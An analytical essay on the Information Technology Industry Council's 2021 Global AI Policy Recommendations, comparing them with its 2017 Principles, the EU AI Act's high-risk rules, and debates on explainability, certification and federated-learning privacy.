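# The Information Technology Industry Council's Global AI Policy Recommendations (2021)

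## Who wrote the recommendations, and what they cover

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association in Washington, D.C., that represents technology companies to governments. In March 2021 it published its *Global AI Policy Recommendations* (the 2021 Recommendations), a set of proposals on how governments should promote and regulate artificial intelligence. ITI wants public money for AI research and skills, access to government data, and more government purchases of AI products. It wants new rules only where existing law leaves gaps, and wants them based on international standards so that they match across countries.

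ITI dates from 1916. In a June 2022 submission to the Brazilian Senate, ITI (2022) said it had 80 members, including internet and e-commerce companies, network equipment makers, hardware and software companies, and consumer electronics firms. A profile in Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel as members. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that the AI developer Anthropic was quitting ITI over a national security dispute about chips.

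Companies of this kind sell the same products in many countries, and differences between national laws raise their costs. A model text lets ITI make one agreed argument everywhere, and by 2022 it had shared the 2021 Recommendations with governments around the world. ITI still works this way. In December 2026, ITI (2026) proposed a unified federal approach to regulating frontier AI (the most capable models) as a new US Congress prepared to take up the subject.

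### The 2017 Principles

The 2021 Recommendations build on a shorter document, ITI's AI Policy Principles of October 2017 (the 2017 Principles). ITI's members spent a year on the 2017 Principles, according to Associations Now's *Tech Lobby Group’s AI Principles* (2017). The five-page document has three parts, which cover what industry would do, what governments should do, and what the two could do together.

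Industry's own commitments came first. In the passages that 9to5Mac reprinted, the companies accepted responsibility for building principles into the design of AI "beyond compliance with existing laws" and for taking steps against misuse they could reasonably predict. They also committed to reducing bias in automated decisions and to finding a "reasonable accountability framework" for cases where a machine decides in place of a person.

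ITI wanted governments to fund research, protect source code and proprietary algorithms, and exercise "caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes". It argued that uses of AI vary too widely for a single regulatory approach, and that overregulation would keep products off the market, particularly those of start-ups and smaller businesses. The part on partnerships dealt mostly with education and training. There ITI, itself an association of incumbents, also warned that AI could widen gaps in wages and wealth if its value went only to incumbents.

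Axios reported in *Tech companies pledge to use artificial intelligence responsibly* that the companies hoped to win over critics in Washington and hold off regulation by showing that they could police themselves. Dean Garfield, then ITI's president, told Axios that the industry had learned painful lessons from staying out of earlier debates about technology and society.

Associations Now described the reviews as mixed. Nextgov's *Tech Industry Group Releases Artificial Intelligence Policy Guide* (2017) noted favourable accompanying statements from IBM, Microsoft, AMD and NCR, but these are weak evidence of outside support because IBM and Microsoft were ITI members. The criticism came largely from one article, which Gizmodo Australia carried and Associations Now quoted. In it, Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics and technology group at California Polytechnic State University, described ITI's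 approach as self-regulation and compared it to letting the fox guard the henhouse, because nobody could punish a company that did not comply.

But Lin also told Gizmodo that governments that regulate too early may bet on the wrong standards, and that each technology should be judged on its merits. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, thought regulation would eventually be necessary but wanted more research first into what good regulation would look like. Gizmodo itself was harsher. It called the principles self-serving and objected to a rich industry's request for public money and to the lack of any commitment to fund AI safety research.

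Calling the 2017 Principles "self-regulation" is not quite fair, since ITI accepted that some sectors might need rules of their own. But Lin's point about enforcement still holds, because a voluntary pledge gives an injured customer or a regulator very little to hold a company to.

### What had changed by March 2021

By 2020 some observers thought the time for principles was running out. Jessica Fjeld, lead author of a Harvard report on AI principles, compared them to a map, which is useful to regulators but no substitute for making the journey. Her remarks in the Berkman Klein Center's *Google and Microsoft shouldn't decide how technology is regulated* (2020) were about large technology companies in general, not ITI, but she too compared letting companies decide how they are regulated to letting a fox guard the henhouse.

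Meanwhile, at least 60 countries had adopted some form of AI policy since 2017, according to *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021). Three developments matter most for understanding ITI's recommendations.

- In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles. These are non-binding principles for trustworthy AI, together with a definition of an AI system that lawmakers have used widely. More than 40 countries adopted them, by the count in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles*.
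- In November 2020 the US Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued guidance to federal agencies on regulating AI applications. ITI later summed up the American approach as voluntary and based on principles.
- The European Commission was about to propose the EU AI Act. It did so in April 2021, according to Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence*, a month after ITI's document.

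The European proposal was both risk-based and horizontal. Risk-based regulation ties a company's duties to the harm that a particular use of AI could do. ITI gives the example of airport baggage software, which poses no risk to fundamental rights, whereas human resources software may. A horizontal law covers AI in every sector, instead of setting separate rules for medicine, finance, transport and so on. ITI favours the risk-based approach but argues against AI-specific laws. It uses "horizontal" in a different sense when it calls AI a "horizontal technology", meaning one that every sector uses, and it argues from this that governments should start with the rules that already cover each use.

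The prospect of many such laws explains the word "global" in ITI's title. The concern was not limited to industry, as Kerry and his co-authors also warned in their report for Brookings that divergent regulation can hinder innovation and the spread of AI.

### The text and its versions

NIGP (2023), an association of public procurement officials, lists ITI's PDF in its document library as ITI_GlobalAIPrinciples_032321_v3.pdf, where 032321 presumably stands for 23 March 2021. Only NIGP's members can download that copy, but the Brazilian Senate has published the full text in Portuguese and English. On 10 June 2022 Husani Durans de Jesus, who handled policy for the Americas at ITI, emailed a commission of jurists that was drafting an AI bill for the Senate. He attached comments in both languages, each with the 2021 Recommendations annexed, and a set of slides.

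The Portuguese annex is dated March 2021, and the English one is undated. The Portuguese glossary includes definitions from the European Commission and its expert group on AI, which the English glossary lacks. The English annex, unlike the Portuguese, gives the example of a rule for financial modelling that accidentally covers software for finding cancer in medical images.

One substantive difference between the English and Portuguese annexes concerns the role of standards. In the English, ITI encourages policymakers to look to voluntary standards "before seeking to regulate", as a way to bridge gaps in the law. In the Portuguese, ITI asks them to consider, before they draft a law, how international standards can inform it. A standard might take the place of a law only under the English wording. In the Portuguese, ITI also warns against unnecessary "technical barriers to trade" (*barreiras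 técnicas ao comércio*), a term from World Trade Organization rules, where the English has only "international barriers".

The English annex is probably an earlier draft. ITI's English slides from June 2022 match the Portuguese annex's wording on standards. ITI was also already using the trade term in spring 2021, when it co-signed the *Multi Association Recommendations for the G20 to Drive the Global Digital Recovery* (2021). The English annex also has mistakes that an editor would normally catch, such as a recommendation to governments that begins "Partnering with". This evidence is not conclusive, because the Portuguese annex has mistakes too. Both annexes repeat a sentence about the scope of regulation within a single paragraph, and both refer to the wrong appendix for the glossary. English quotations from the 2021 Recommendations below follow the English annex.

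### The five parts

The 2021 Recommendations contain 21 items, all for governments, in five parts: innovation and investment, public understanding and trust, security and privacy, approaches to regulation, and global engagement. They have no list of company commitments like the one that opened ITI's 2017 text.

ITI presents public trust largely as a route to adoption. It expects more dialogue between companies and the communities their systems affect to increase trust, and with it the use of AI. Its most concrete proposal is for governments to fund or partner in university programmes where data science students work on real projects with communities in need. The students would learn that much of the job is understanding a problem and the people who have it, and the communities would learn what AI can and cannot do for them. The rest of this part covers explanations of AI decisions, certification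 and responsible design.

On security, ITI says that attackers have automated their methods and that defenders need AI to keep up. It therefore wants privacy rules to expressly allow the use of personal information, such as IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet), to spot malicious activity. It wants organisations to treat their own AI systems as possible points of attack and include them in security testing. It also wants governments to favour published encryption algorithms and limit access to encryption keys.

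ITI also asks governments to invest in defences against adversarial AI, in which an attacker makes small, calculated changes to an input so that it looks normal but a machine-learning model misreads it. It asks them to check that their own policies do not hinder industry's work on these defences. For personal data in training sets, ITI proposes anonymisation or aggregation thorough enough that nobody can re-identify the individuals.

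The part on regulation covers the scope of any AI rule, the criteria for high-risk uses, and the search for gaps in existing law. The part on global engagement covers cooperation between governments, data flows across borders, and standards.

Two appendices follow. One gives use cases, all of them success stories, from the environment, cybersecurity, healthcare and financial services. They range from computer vision that gauges a reef's health by tracking its fish to software that speeds up the analysis of medical images. The financial examples include lending models that use data beyond the credit score, so that small businesses can get loans they might not otherwise qualify for. ITI does not discuss applicants whom such a model wrongly turns down, although it counts discrimination among the harms that make a use high-risk.

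The other appendix is a glossary. ITI lists several definitions of AI there and does not tell governments which to adopt. The OECD's definition covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, with varying degrees of autonomy. ITI's own definition, from 2017, is looser and refers to technologies that learn, reason and adapt in ways inspired by the human mind. The entry on fundamental human rights probably matters most in practice. ITI includes physical integrity, health, privacy, democracy, expression, freedom and non-discrimination among these rights, and concedes that uses of AI that affect them "could more reasonably be expected to fall under stricter rules".

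### What governments should fund and buy

The innovation part comes first in the document, and here ITI's requests lie closest to its members' business. It has five recommendations.

ITI first calls for a skilled and diverse workforce. It asks for modernised recruitment, training and retraining programmes that industry helps to shape, apprenticeships, technical education and online courses. It adds that AI is not only a technical matter. It wants schools to teach flexible skills and problem solving from early childhood, and university AI programmes to include the social sciences, the humanities and history throughout, rather than only in a separate "AI ethics" unit. ITI's members would gain a larger pool of recruits, at least partly at public expense, but other employers would too, and the workers would keep their skills.

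For research, ITI wants tax or other incentives and more government funding for both basic science and AI. It gives the usual reason, that governments are the main source of money for long-term, high-risk research. Its list of fields includes robotics, language processing, fraud detection and human augmentation, along with methods for securing machine-learning systems and for training them without exposing private data. Elsewhere it asks for research on explaining AI decisions. This partly answers Gizmodo's 2017 complaint, although long-term AI safety research is still not on the list.

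ITI asks governments to release more of their data in machine-readable form and across borders. It argues that more data leads to better-trained algorithms and so to better products. It suggests that governments might also curate labelled, diverse and representative data sets for training. That work is expensive, and companies would otherwise have to do much of it themselves. But universities and start-ups could use a public data set as well as Google could, so this request seems easier to justify as a public benefit than most of the others.

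The last two recommendations concern government purchases. ITI wants more transparency about which agencies buy AI because this would identify the "AI champions" within government, let slower agencies learn from them through forums and briefings, and help governments move resources to speed up adoption. It does not give public accountability as a reason, or mention citizens who might want to know which systems make decisions about them.

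It then asks governments to prioritise AI when they modernise their computer systems, with "ample investments" in AI and in robotic process automation, which is software that does repetitive office tasks. It also asks them to prioritise security products that use machine learning. The argument is that officials could use the government's own data and make better-informed decisions for the people they serve.

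Those purchases would be revenue for ITI's members. Nextgov noted in 2017 that ITI represents government contractors. The *Information Technology Industry Council* entry from NASCIO, the association of US state chief information officers, describes an ITI team that works on federal, state and local procurement policy. The advice may still be right, since many government systems are old and some AI tools would no doubt improve them. But ITI gives no costs, no example of an agency that saved money or served people better, and no account of purchases that failed.

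ITI does not ask an agency to show that an AI product would do the job better than ordinary software. It is much stricter about regulation, which it wants governments to adopt only "where absolutely necessary" and after fully evaluating every alternative.

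## When to regulate AI, and what counts as high risk

ITI's short introduction and three recommendations on regulation amount to a procedure for governments. A government should first identify a specific harm, then find the existing laws that cover it and clarify how they apply to AI. If those laws leave a gap, the government should consider voluntary standards before writing a new rule, and any new rule should cover only that gap.

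### The steps before a new law

If a ministry feared that software for ranking job applicants unfairly rejected women, ITI's procedure would have it study that harm rather than "AI in employment" as a whole. The ministry would check whether laws on sex discrimination and personal data already forbid the harm, as they would in many countries. It would then tell employers how to comply, for example by describing the tests they should run before relying on a ranking tool. Any new rule would come last and might require no more than keeping the test results.

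ITI suggests that explaining existing law may matter even more than filling gaps in it, partly because many customers, particularly in heavily regulated industries, hesitate to use AI services when they cannot tell how to use them lawfully. ITI thinks detailed technical guidance would give them confidence. This is one of the better ideas in the document. Guidance is usually quicker to produce than a statute, and it helps the people the law protects as well as the companies selling AI, since a bank that knows what the law requires is more likely to comply.

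The threshold for new rules is unclear because ITI states it in two ways. In the summary, a gap in existing law is enough to justify "incremental new rules". In the body, regulation has to be "absolutely necessary". Gaps are common, but almost no rule would meet the second test, because someone can nearly always argue that a voluntary standard or a company's own policy might do the same job. ITI does not say how long a government should wait for voluntary measures to work, or what would show that they had failed.

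The procedure also leaves the burden of proof with the government. Officials have to show that there is a harm and a gap, and that milder measures are inadequate, while a company has to show nothing new before it sells a product. This is normal for most goods, but for medicines and aircraft the burden falls on the company. Much of the disagreement about high-risk AI is over whether it is more like most goods or more like medicines and aircraft.

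### Which software counts as AI

ITI warns that the term "AI" could cover many kinds of systems and processes. It asks lawmakers to distinguish between traditional software, which follows predictable rules, and systems that learn from data and experience. Traditional software has long been used in safety-critical systems, from flight control to pacemakers, and ITI seems to assume that the rules for aircraft and medical devices cover it well enough. It also wants lawmakers to specify which part of an AI system they mean, since the components include data sets and computing power as well as algorithms.

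Companies care about the definition because it determines how many of their products a law covers. In its 2022 submission to the Brazilian Senate, ITI warned that a broad definition could cover almost all modern software, including automation. A firm with hundreds of products might then have to assess each one, if only to show that the heavier duties do not apply.

One reason for the distinction, unrelated to cost, is that an inspector can read rules written by programmers, but if a system that learned from data turns down an applicant, even its developer may not know what rule it applied.

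But the distinction between systems that learn and those that don't fits badly with the rest of ITI's argument. ITI wants regulation to be "design-neutral", and whether a program learns is part of its design. A fixed formula can do as much damage as a learned one. *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé, 2021), published by the digital rights organisation Access Now, gives the example of "relatively basic" automated systems that entrenched inequality in student grading. A law that covered only learning systems could miss these.

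The OECD definition, which ITI also wanted the EU to follow more closely, does not mention learning, so it too lacks the distinction ITI wants between systems that learn and those that do not. ITI nonetheless recommended it to Brazil, saying that it addresses the need to focus on systems that learn.

### ITI's test for high risk

ITI considers an AI decision high-risk "when a negative outcome could have a significant impact on people", and mentions health, safety, freedom, discrimination and human rights in particular. It advises against classifying by sector because it thinks the categories would be too broad. This was still being debated in March 2021. According to Access Now, the European Commission's 2020 White Paper proposed treating a use as high-risk if both the sector and the intended use involved significant risks, though some uses, such as hiring, might always count.

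ITI treats sector as one of several factors, along with the use case, the system's complexity, the probability of the worst case, how irreversible the harm would be, and whether it would fall on individuals or larger groups. It also lists "other criteria" without naming them.

ITI's definition of high risk does not quite match its factors for assessing risk. The definition requires only that a bad outcome could be serious, while the factors also include how likely it is. Software with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone is high-risk by the definition but perhaps not by the factors. ITI also does not say how a system's complexity should affect the assessment. Complex systems are harder to check, but simple ones can still wrongly reject people.

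ITI mentions three uses that make a fair test of its factors: airport baggage handling, human resources software (here, for hiring), and lending based on data beyond credit scores. It does not apply the factors to any of them. Applying them gives roughly the following.

| Factor | Baggage handling | Hiring | Lending on data beyond credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | Aviation | Employment | Finance |
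| Use case | Moving suitcases | Ranking or rejecting applicants | Approving or refusing loans |
| Complexity | Fairly low | Varies by product | Often high, with many kinds of data |
| Worst case | Lost bags and delayed flights | Systematic discrimination | Systematic discrimination, or failed businesses |
| Probability of the worst case | Fairly easy to estimate from past failures | Hard to estimate from outside the company | Hard to estimate from outside the company |
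| Irreversibility | Low | Mixed: other jobs exist, but this one has gone | Mixed: other lenders exist, but a firm short of cash may close |
| People affected | Many, slightly | Many, if employers use the same product | Many, if the lender is large |

Baggage handling is a clear example in support of ITI's objection to defining high risk by sector, because a misrouted suitcase endangers no one, even though aviation is dangerous. Baggage software also seems to fall outside the high-risk uses that the EU AI Act lists in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, one of which is critical infrastructure, and the section on that area in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deals with digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not airports. Baggage software could still qualify under Article 6,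 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, which also classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that already need an outside check.

Hiring is nearly as easy to classify. ITI's contrast with baggage software suggests it is high-risk, and the EU AI Act lists recruitment and selection as high-risk.

Regulators could disagree about whether AI used in lending is high risk. ITI presents lending models that use additional data only as a benefit, and they may well help some borrowers. But the additional data can also act as a proxy for race or neighbourhood, and so lead to discrimination.

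ITI gives no weights for its factors and no threshold for high risk, so two regulators could apply the factors faithfully and disagree. Suppose a lender scores 500,000 applicants a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them. One regulator might decide that the use is not high-risk, since each applicant has only a 1% chance of a wrong refusal and can try another lender. Another might decide that it is high-risk because 5,000 people a year are wrongly refused loans, some will lose a business as a result, and the errors may fall mostly on one ethnic group.

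It also does not say whether a benefit to some borrowers can offset a harm to others. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Ten Recommendations for Global AI Regulation* (2023) advises considering risks and benefits "holistically". A regulator who took that advice might treat the lending model more leniently.

EU lawmakers dealt with the problem by making a list. Annex III includes AI systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. The European Commission describes the list as exhaustive, and says that a system's intended purpose determines whether it is on it. Adding a human reviewer does not take a product off the list. Some exceptions do apply:

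- Systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud are outside the category.
- So are systems that only set prices, even if they use somebody else's credit scores. A single system that both assesses and prices is inside.
- The draft guidelines also leave out credit that the Commission considers non-essential, such as travel loans and borrowing to trade securities.
- A maker can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. This is not possible if the system profiles people, which most credit scoring of individuals probably does.

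Whether ITI's lending example is high-risk under the EU's AI Act depends on the language version. The borrowers are small businesses in the English annex, but individuals and small businesses in the Portuguese one. The Act treats scoring individuals for ordinary loans as high-risk, but not scoring only companies. Under the draft guidelines, scoring an owner whose business is not a separate legal entity is not high-risk either, as long as the system uses only business data. A model that also used the owner's personal finances would presumably be high-risk.

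A list is more predictable than a set of unweighted factors, but it is not simple. The Commission's draft has more than 140 pages on Annex III alone. A list can also be arbitrary, since a model that discriminates in travel loans is not obviously more acceptable than one that discriminates in car loans.

### The argument for technology-neutral law

ITI argues that AI-specific laws would go against technological neutrality, the principle that the law should govern what people do, not which tools they use. It adds that such laws would probably become obsolete and might be out of proportion to the risks of particular uses.

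Good arguments support this. An employer who refuses to hire women does the same wrong whether they use a questionnaire, a spreadsheet or a neural network. If the law is stricter about neural networks, some employers will switch to a cruder tool that discriminates just as much. A separate AI law can also give the maker of a medical device two sets of duties for one product, and these may conflict.

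The history of the EU AI Act partly supports the worry about obsolescence. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models (such as the large language models behind chatbots) to the Commission's 2021 proposal. They then amended the Act in 2026, before it had taken full effect. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendment moved the main deadline for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mostly gave more time.

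The delay also strengthens ITI's case for guidance on how existing law applies to AI. Until the new duties take effect, a job applicant in the EU whom a hiring system wrongly rejects has to rely mainly on that older law.

The main reply is that general laws often depend on somebody noticing the harm and proving it. A woman rejected by a biased hiring system may not know that software made the decision, and she cannot compare her result with those of thousands of other applicants. If the employer bought the system, it may not know about the bias either. The developer has the evidence but no reason to look for it. Access Now gives the example of software that guesses people's gender from their faces. Many people regard it as trivial, but it systematically misgenders trans people.

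ITI conceded part of this in 2022, when it told the Brazilian Senate that product liability law does not always deal effectively with AI, because many parties contribute to a system and some do not know of each other. Yet in the same submission it advised governments not to change liability law without "solid evidence" that AI had harmed consumers and that existing law had denied them redress. This is close to circular, because if the harm is hard to detect, solid evidence may appear only after a law requires companies to test their systems and keep records.

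Technological neutrality is compatible with this reply. A neutral rule could require testing and records for every automated hiring decision, whether or not the software learns. It would also fit ITI's procedure if the government counted missing evidence as a gap. The principle seems to be a good argument against tying a law's scope to a technique, but ITI also uses it to argue against new duties, where it seems weak.

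### Rights or risks

ITI and the European Commission disagreed about AI-specific law, but they agreed that duties should increase with risk. Access Now rejected that premise in an article in February 2021, a month before ITI published its recommendations. The article was about the Commission's plans, but most of it also applies to ITI's recommendations.

Hidvegi and colleagues argued that risk assessment is sensible for managing a company's own operations but protects other people's rights poorly, because it invites the company to balance those rights against its interests. The company also has an incentive to play down the risks, and if it wrongly classifies a dangerous use as low-risk, that use escapes oversight altogether. They also argued that some uses, such as remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), are incompatible with human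 rights, so no safeguard can make the risk acceptable.

They proposed to reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to develop or deploy an AI system, in any field, would first have to show through a human rights impact assessment that it did not violate rights. The worst uses would be illegal. Access Now and 61 other organisations had asked the Commission for such "red lines", and Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence to Protect Rights* (2021) describes a letter that more than sixty groups sent to the Commission that January.

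The article quotes a statement that the national data protection authorities made while the EU was negotiating its data protection law. They objected to treating risk as an alternative to rights, but accepted it as a "scalable and proportionate approach to compliance". On this view, everyone keeps the same rights whatever the risk, and the risk determines only how much a company must do in advance to respect them. The right not to suffer discrimination would still apply to an airport's baggage software, but it would be wasteful to make the airport prove that the software doesn't discriminate.

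Access Now's proposal also needs some sorting by risk to be workable, since it would otherwise require impact assessments for many low-risk AI systems, such as spam filters. The article does allow risk assessment after the impact assessment. In November 2021 Access Now helped draft a statement by 115 organisations, AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, which asked for a "cohesive, flexible and future-proof" approach to risk rather than for its removal. That may have been a tactical choice, as the Commission had already published its proposal. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer still argues that the Act's approach to risk undermines its protection of human rights.

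The answer works better for the EU AI Act than for ITI's document. The Act combines graded duties with outright bans, so it at least partly meets the point about unacceptable uses. ITI's procedure starts from existing law, so it leaves existing rights in place. But ITI also wants policymakers to identify "appropriate roles" for developers and users in judging risk, and its recommendations include no safeguard against a company that underestimates the risks of its own product.

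The two camps also disagree about how many uses should count as high risk. Some participants in the European debate wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". Access Now replied that the purpose of identifying risks is to protect people, and that keeping the number low should not be a goal in itself. Access Now's logic seems right, although a category that covered most AI would do little to help regulators decide where to look first.

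### What ITI left out

The 2021 Recommendations contain no list of uses that governments should ban. Under ITI's procedure, a government could still ban a use if it found a ban absolutely necessary. In 2022, ITI listed its concerns about the EU proposal for the Brazilian Senate, and the proposal's bans were not among them. The EU has since expanded its restrictions on uses such as intimate deepfakes made without consent, through the 2026 amendment that also delayed other duties, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

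ITI also makes no recommendations on enforcement. It does not discuss which authority should supervise AI, what penalties that authority could impose, or how an injured person could complain, and it does not propose that companies report serious incidents. Its preference for existing law partly explains these omissions, because privacy and medical device regulators already have powers. But where no regulator covers a use of AI, nobody would collect the reports of harm that the first step of ITI's procedure requires.

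The recommendations also omit general-purpose models. This is more forgivable, since the Commission's proposal a month later had no chapter on them either, although OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 in June 2020. The omission shows a limit of judging risk by use, as ITI does, because a general-purpose model has no single use when its developer releases it. The same model can draft a birthday greeting or screen job applicants. ITI made a similar point in 2022 about open-source programmers, who may never learn that their code ended up in a high-risk product. The final EU AI Act therefore regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament.

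ITI's recommendations do not mention catastrophic risk. Their risk factors include the worst case and the number of people it would affect, and a regulator could stretch these to cover a disaster. But ITI contrasts individuals with "larger groups of people", and its examples are ordinary commercial products. It suggests no duties for a developer whose model might help someone build a weapon or might escape its operators' control.

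Europe now sets out such duties in some detail. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how companies should divide responsibility for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. They have to assign oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. After its 2021 recommendations, ITI published an AI Accountability Framework that covers frontier models, MeriTalk reported.

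## Explanations, certification and international standards

The 2021 Recommendations also cover tools a government might use to make AI trustworthy, with or without a new law. These are mainly explanations of decisions, certification, security measures and technical standards. ITI had worked out much of its thinking on explanations and certification five months earlier, in its comments (ITI, 2020) on a draft paper about explainable AI by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency.

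### Explaining decisions

ITI distinguishes two kinds of explanation by audience. Understandability means that a lay person, such as a customer or a business executive, can see how an algorithm works and why it made a decision. Interpretability means that a machine-learning expert can see why it made the decision. If a bank refuses a loan based on a model's output, the applicant might learn that her debts were too high for her income, while the bank's engineers might study how much weight the model gave to each of several hundred inputs.

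ITI would not require explanations for every use of AI. In 2020 it thought that a medical diagnosis or a mortgage decision would need an explanation, but that an app that turns profile pictures into Renaissance portraits would not. This seems right, because people who get too many explanations stop reading them, and ITI worries about "decision fatigue".

Even for risky uses, ITI wants governments to weigh a person's right to an explanation against companies' trade secrets and the chance that attackers could exploit the information. But this conflict is smaller than ITI suggests. Its own 2020 comments recommended counterfactual explanations, which tell a rejected loan applicant what change, such as a higher income or more assets, would have led the bank to approve the loan. A competitor would learn very little from one such explanation. Someone who collected thousands might be able to copy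 the model or learn to game it, so the concern has some force for explanations in bulk, but it is a poor reason to refuse an explanation to an individual.

ITI adds that explanations help people understand how AI will benefit them, but an applicant who has been turned down for a mortgage probably wants to know why.

### The claim about outliers

ITI's weakest argument about explanations concerns outliers, or results that differ sharply from the rest. ITI warns against rules that treat outliers as a flaw in the whole system. It claims that nobody needs an explanation for a true outlier because "the algorithm will learn and dismiss it in later iterations". It wants any guidelines to cover a statistically meaningful number of results rather than isolated anomalies. In 2020 ITI had only asked NIST how the need for explanations changes as a self-learning system improves, but by 2021 it was confident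 of the answer without giving any evidence for it.

This is partly reasonable, because a regulator should not condemn a system over one odd decision in a million, and developers rightly discard bad data, such as an applicant aged 430. But a wrong decision about a person is different from a bad data point, and the algorithm often will not correct it. Many companies train a model once and sell it in a fixed form, so it repeats the mistake until they release a new version. Even a model that keeps learning needs data showing that it was wrong, and a lender gets no such data when it refuses a borrower who would have repaid the loan.

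Errors that look isolated may also be concentrated in one small group. Suppose a hospital system screens 200,000 patients, and is wrong about 30% of the 1,000 who belong to a small ethnic minority but only 1% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is about 1.15%, barely above 1%. A regulator who checked 1,000 cases at random would expect to see about five patients from the minority and one or two mistakes about them, which would look like anomalies. Further training to reduce the average error might not help much, because the group is so small. Explanations are one way to find out whether such errors have a common cause, so it makes little sense to skip the explanation on the assumption that an error is isolated.

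### What ITI changed in 2022

ITI (2022) revised some of these positions in *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems*, published that September. It did not repeat the claim about outliers, and it replaced the split between understandability and interpretability with a single term, "explainability", from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989. This is a system's ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way that people can understand. ITI describes explainability somewhat inconsistently, saying first that it answers the question "why" and shortly afterwards that it is more about "how".

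In 2021 ITI treated the right to an explanation as one interest to balance against others. Its most important change, in 2022, was to support laws that would let people get clear information about a decision that harmed their fundamental rights, and challenge the decision. ITI also wanted companies to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, or when one plays a significant part in a decision.

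But ITI attached conditions that mostly favour developers. It wanted transparency duties to apply only after deployment, partly to protect source code, and it wanted only the company deploying a system to be responsible for disclosure, since the developer cannot foresee every use. The second condition makes sense for a notice telling customers that they are talking to a machine, but less so for technical information. ITI suggests that a disclosure to a regulator might include error rates and results on standard tests, and a small firm that has bought a hiring tool would have to get most of this from the developer. ITI asks only that the developer's terms of sale not prohibit disclosure.

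Limiting the duties to deployed systems is harder to defend. One of ITI's reasons for transparency is that it lets regulators evaluate a system's safety, and regulators could prevent more harm by doing this before launch.

ITI rightly says that reading source code would not show why a system made a decision. In a system that learns from data, the code mostly sets out how to train and run the model, while the model's behaviour depends on the numbers it has learned. A regulator would usually find out more by testing the system.

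### Certification

In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets set requirements. Certification is one form of this. ITI accepts that conformity assessment may help people trust AI, but wants governments to use it only alongside other tools, and only after considering whether regulation is warranted. Assessors need a standard to check against, and the checks can raise prices for customers. ITI also fears "a misplaced sense of security", particularly if a system changes after the test. For example, if a fraud detection system is retrained every week on new transactions, a January test may reveal little about the June version.

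This argument is sound, but it supports more testing. A government could require new tests after major updates and monitoring in between. ITI says only that conformity assessment should take account of how AI systems evolve. The argument also fits badly with ITI's claim about outliers, which assumed that systems improve as they change, because ITI concedes here that an early test may reveal little about how a system behaves later.

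ITI wants any certification scheme to stay within existing sector laws, such as those on medical devices and motor vehicles. Assessors in those sectors already know what a dangerous failure looks like, and makers would not need two certificates for one product. But hiring software generally has no such scheme, so under ITI's rule nobody would certify it, even though ITI itself lists human resources as an area where AI may affect fundamental rights.

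### Security and "completely private" data

ITI's five requests on security and privacy are mostly uncontroversial. Even letting companies use IP addresses to find attackers, which may sound like a large exception to privacy rules, would mostly reaffirm an existing rule in Europe. ITI points out that EU data protection law already treats network security as a legitimate interest.

ITI misdescribes federated learning, a way for many phones or hospitals to train one model without pooling their data. Each participant downloads the model, uses its own data to compute how the model's parameters should change, and sends only that update to a central server, which combines the updates. ITI describes this as aggregating data so that individual data points are "completely private", but the server aggregates the updates rather than the data, and an update can reveal the data used to compute it.

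The simplest case is a model that scores loan applicants on two inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Here x₁ and x₂ are the applicant's data, and training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. Suppose a bank calculates an update from a single applicant. The standard method changes b in proportion to a number e, which depends on the model's error, and changes each weight in proportion to e times the matching input. Anyone who sees the update can therefore divide the change in each weight by the change in b to get the exact input. If the weights change by 0.84 and 0.06, and b changes by 0.02, the inputs were 42 and 3, which might mean an income of $42,000 and three existing loans.

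Updates that combine many people's data or come from large neural networks are harder to reverse, but this does not make them safe. In 2019, MIT researchers Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images from a neural network's updates. Engineers can encrypt updates so that the server can recover only their sum, or add random noise, though noise usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Federated learning is not "completely private", though it is still much better for privacy than sending everyone's raw data to one server. ITI seems to have known about related problems. Less than six months later, its submission to NIST (ITI, 2021) listed two other attacks among the weaknesses of AI systems: membership inference, which reveals whether someone's data was in the training set, and model inversion, which reconstructs information about the training data from the finished model.

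### The case for common rules

In the last part of the 2021 Recommendations, ITI calls on governments to align their policies around the OECD AI Principles and to join the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum that was then working on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and commercialisation. In July 2024, the Partnership's members merged it with the OECD's own AI work but kept the name.

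The OECD principles are a natural starting point because many governments had already accepted them. But they are so general that two countries could accept all of them and still disagree about whether employers must test their hiring software. The headings in OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* include accountability, human rights and democratic values, and robustness, security and safety.

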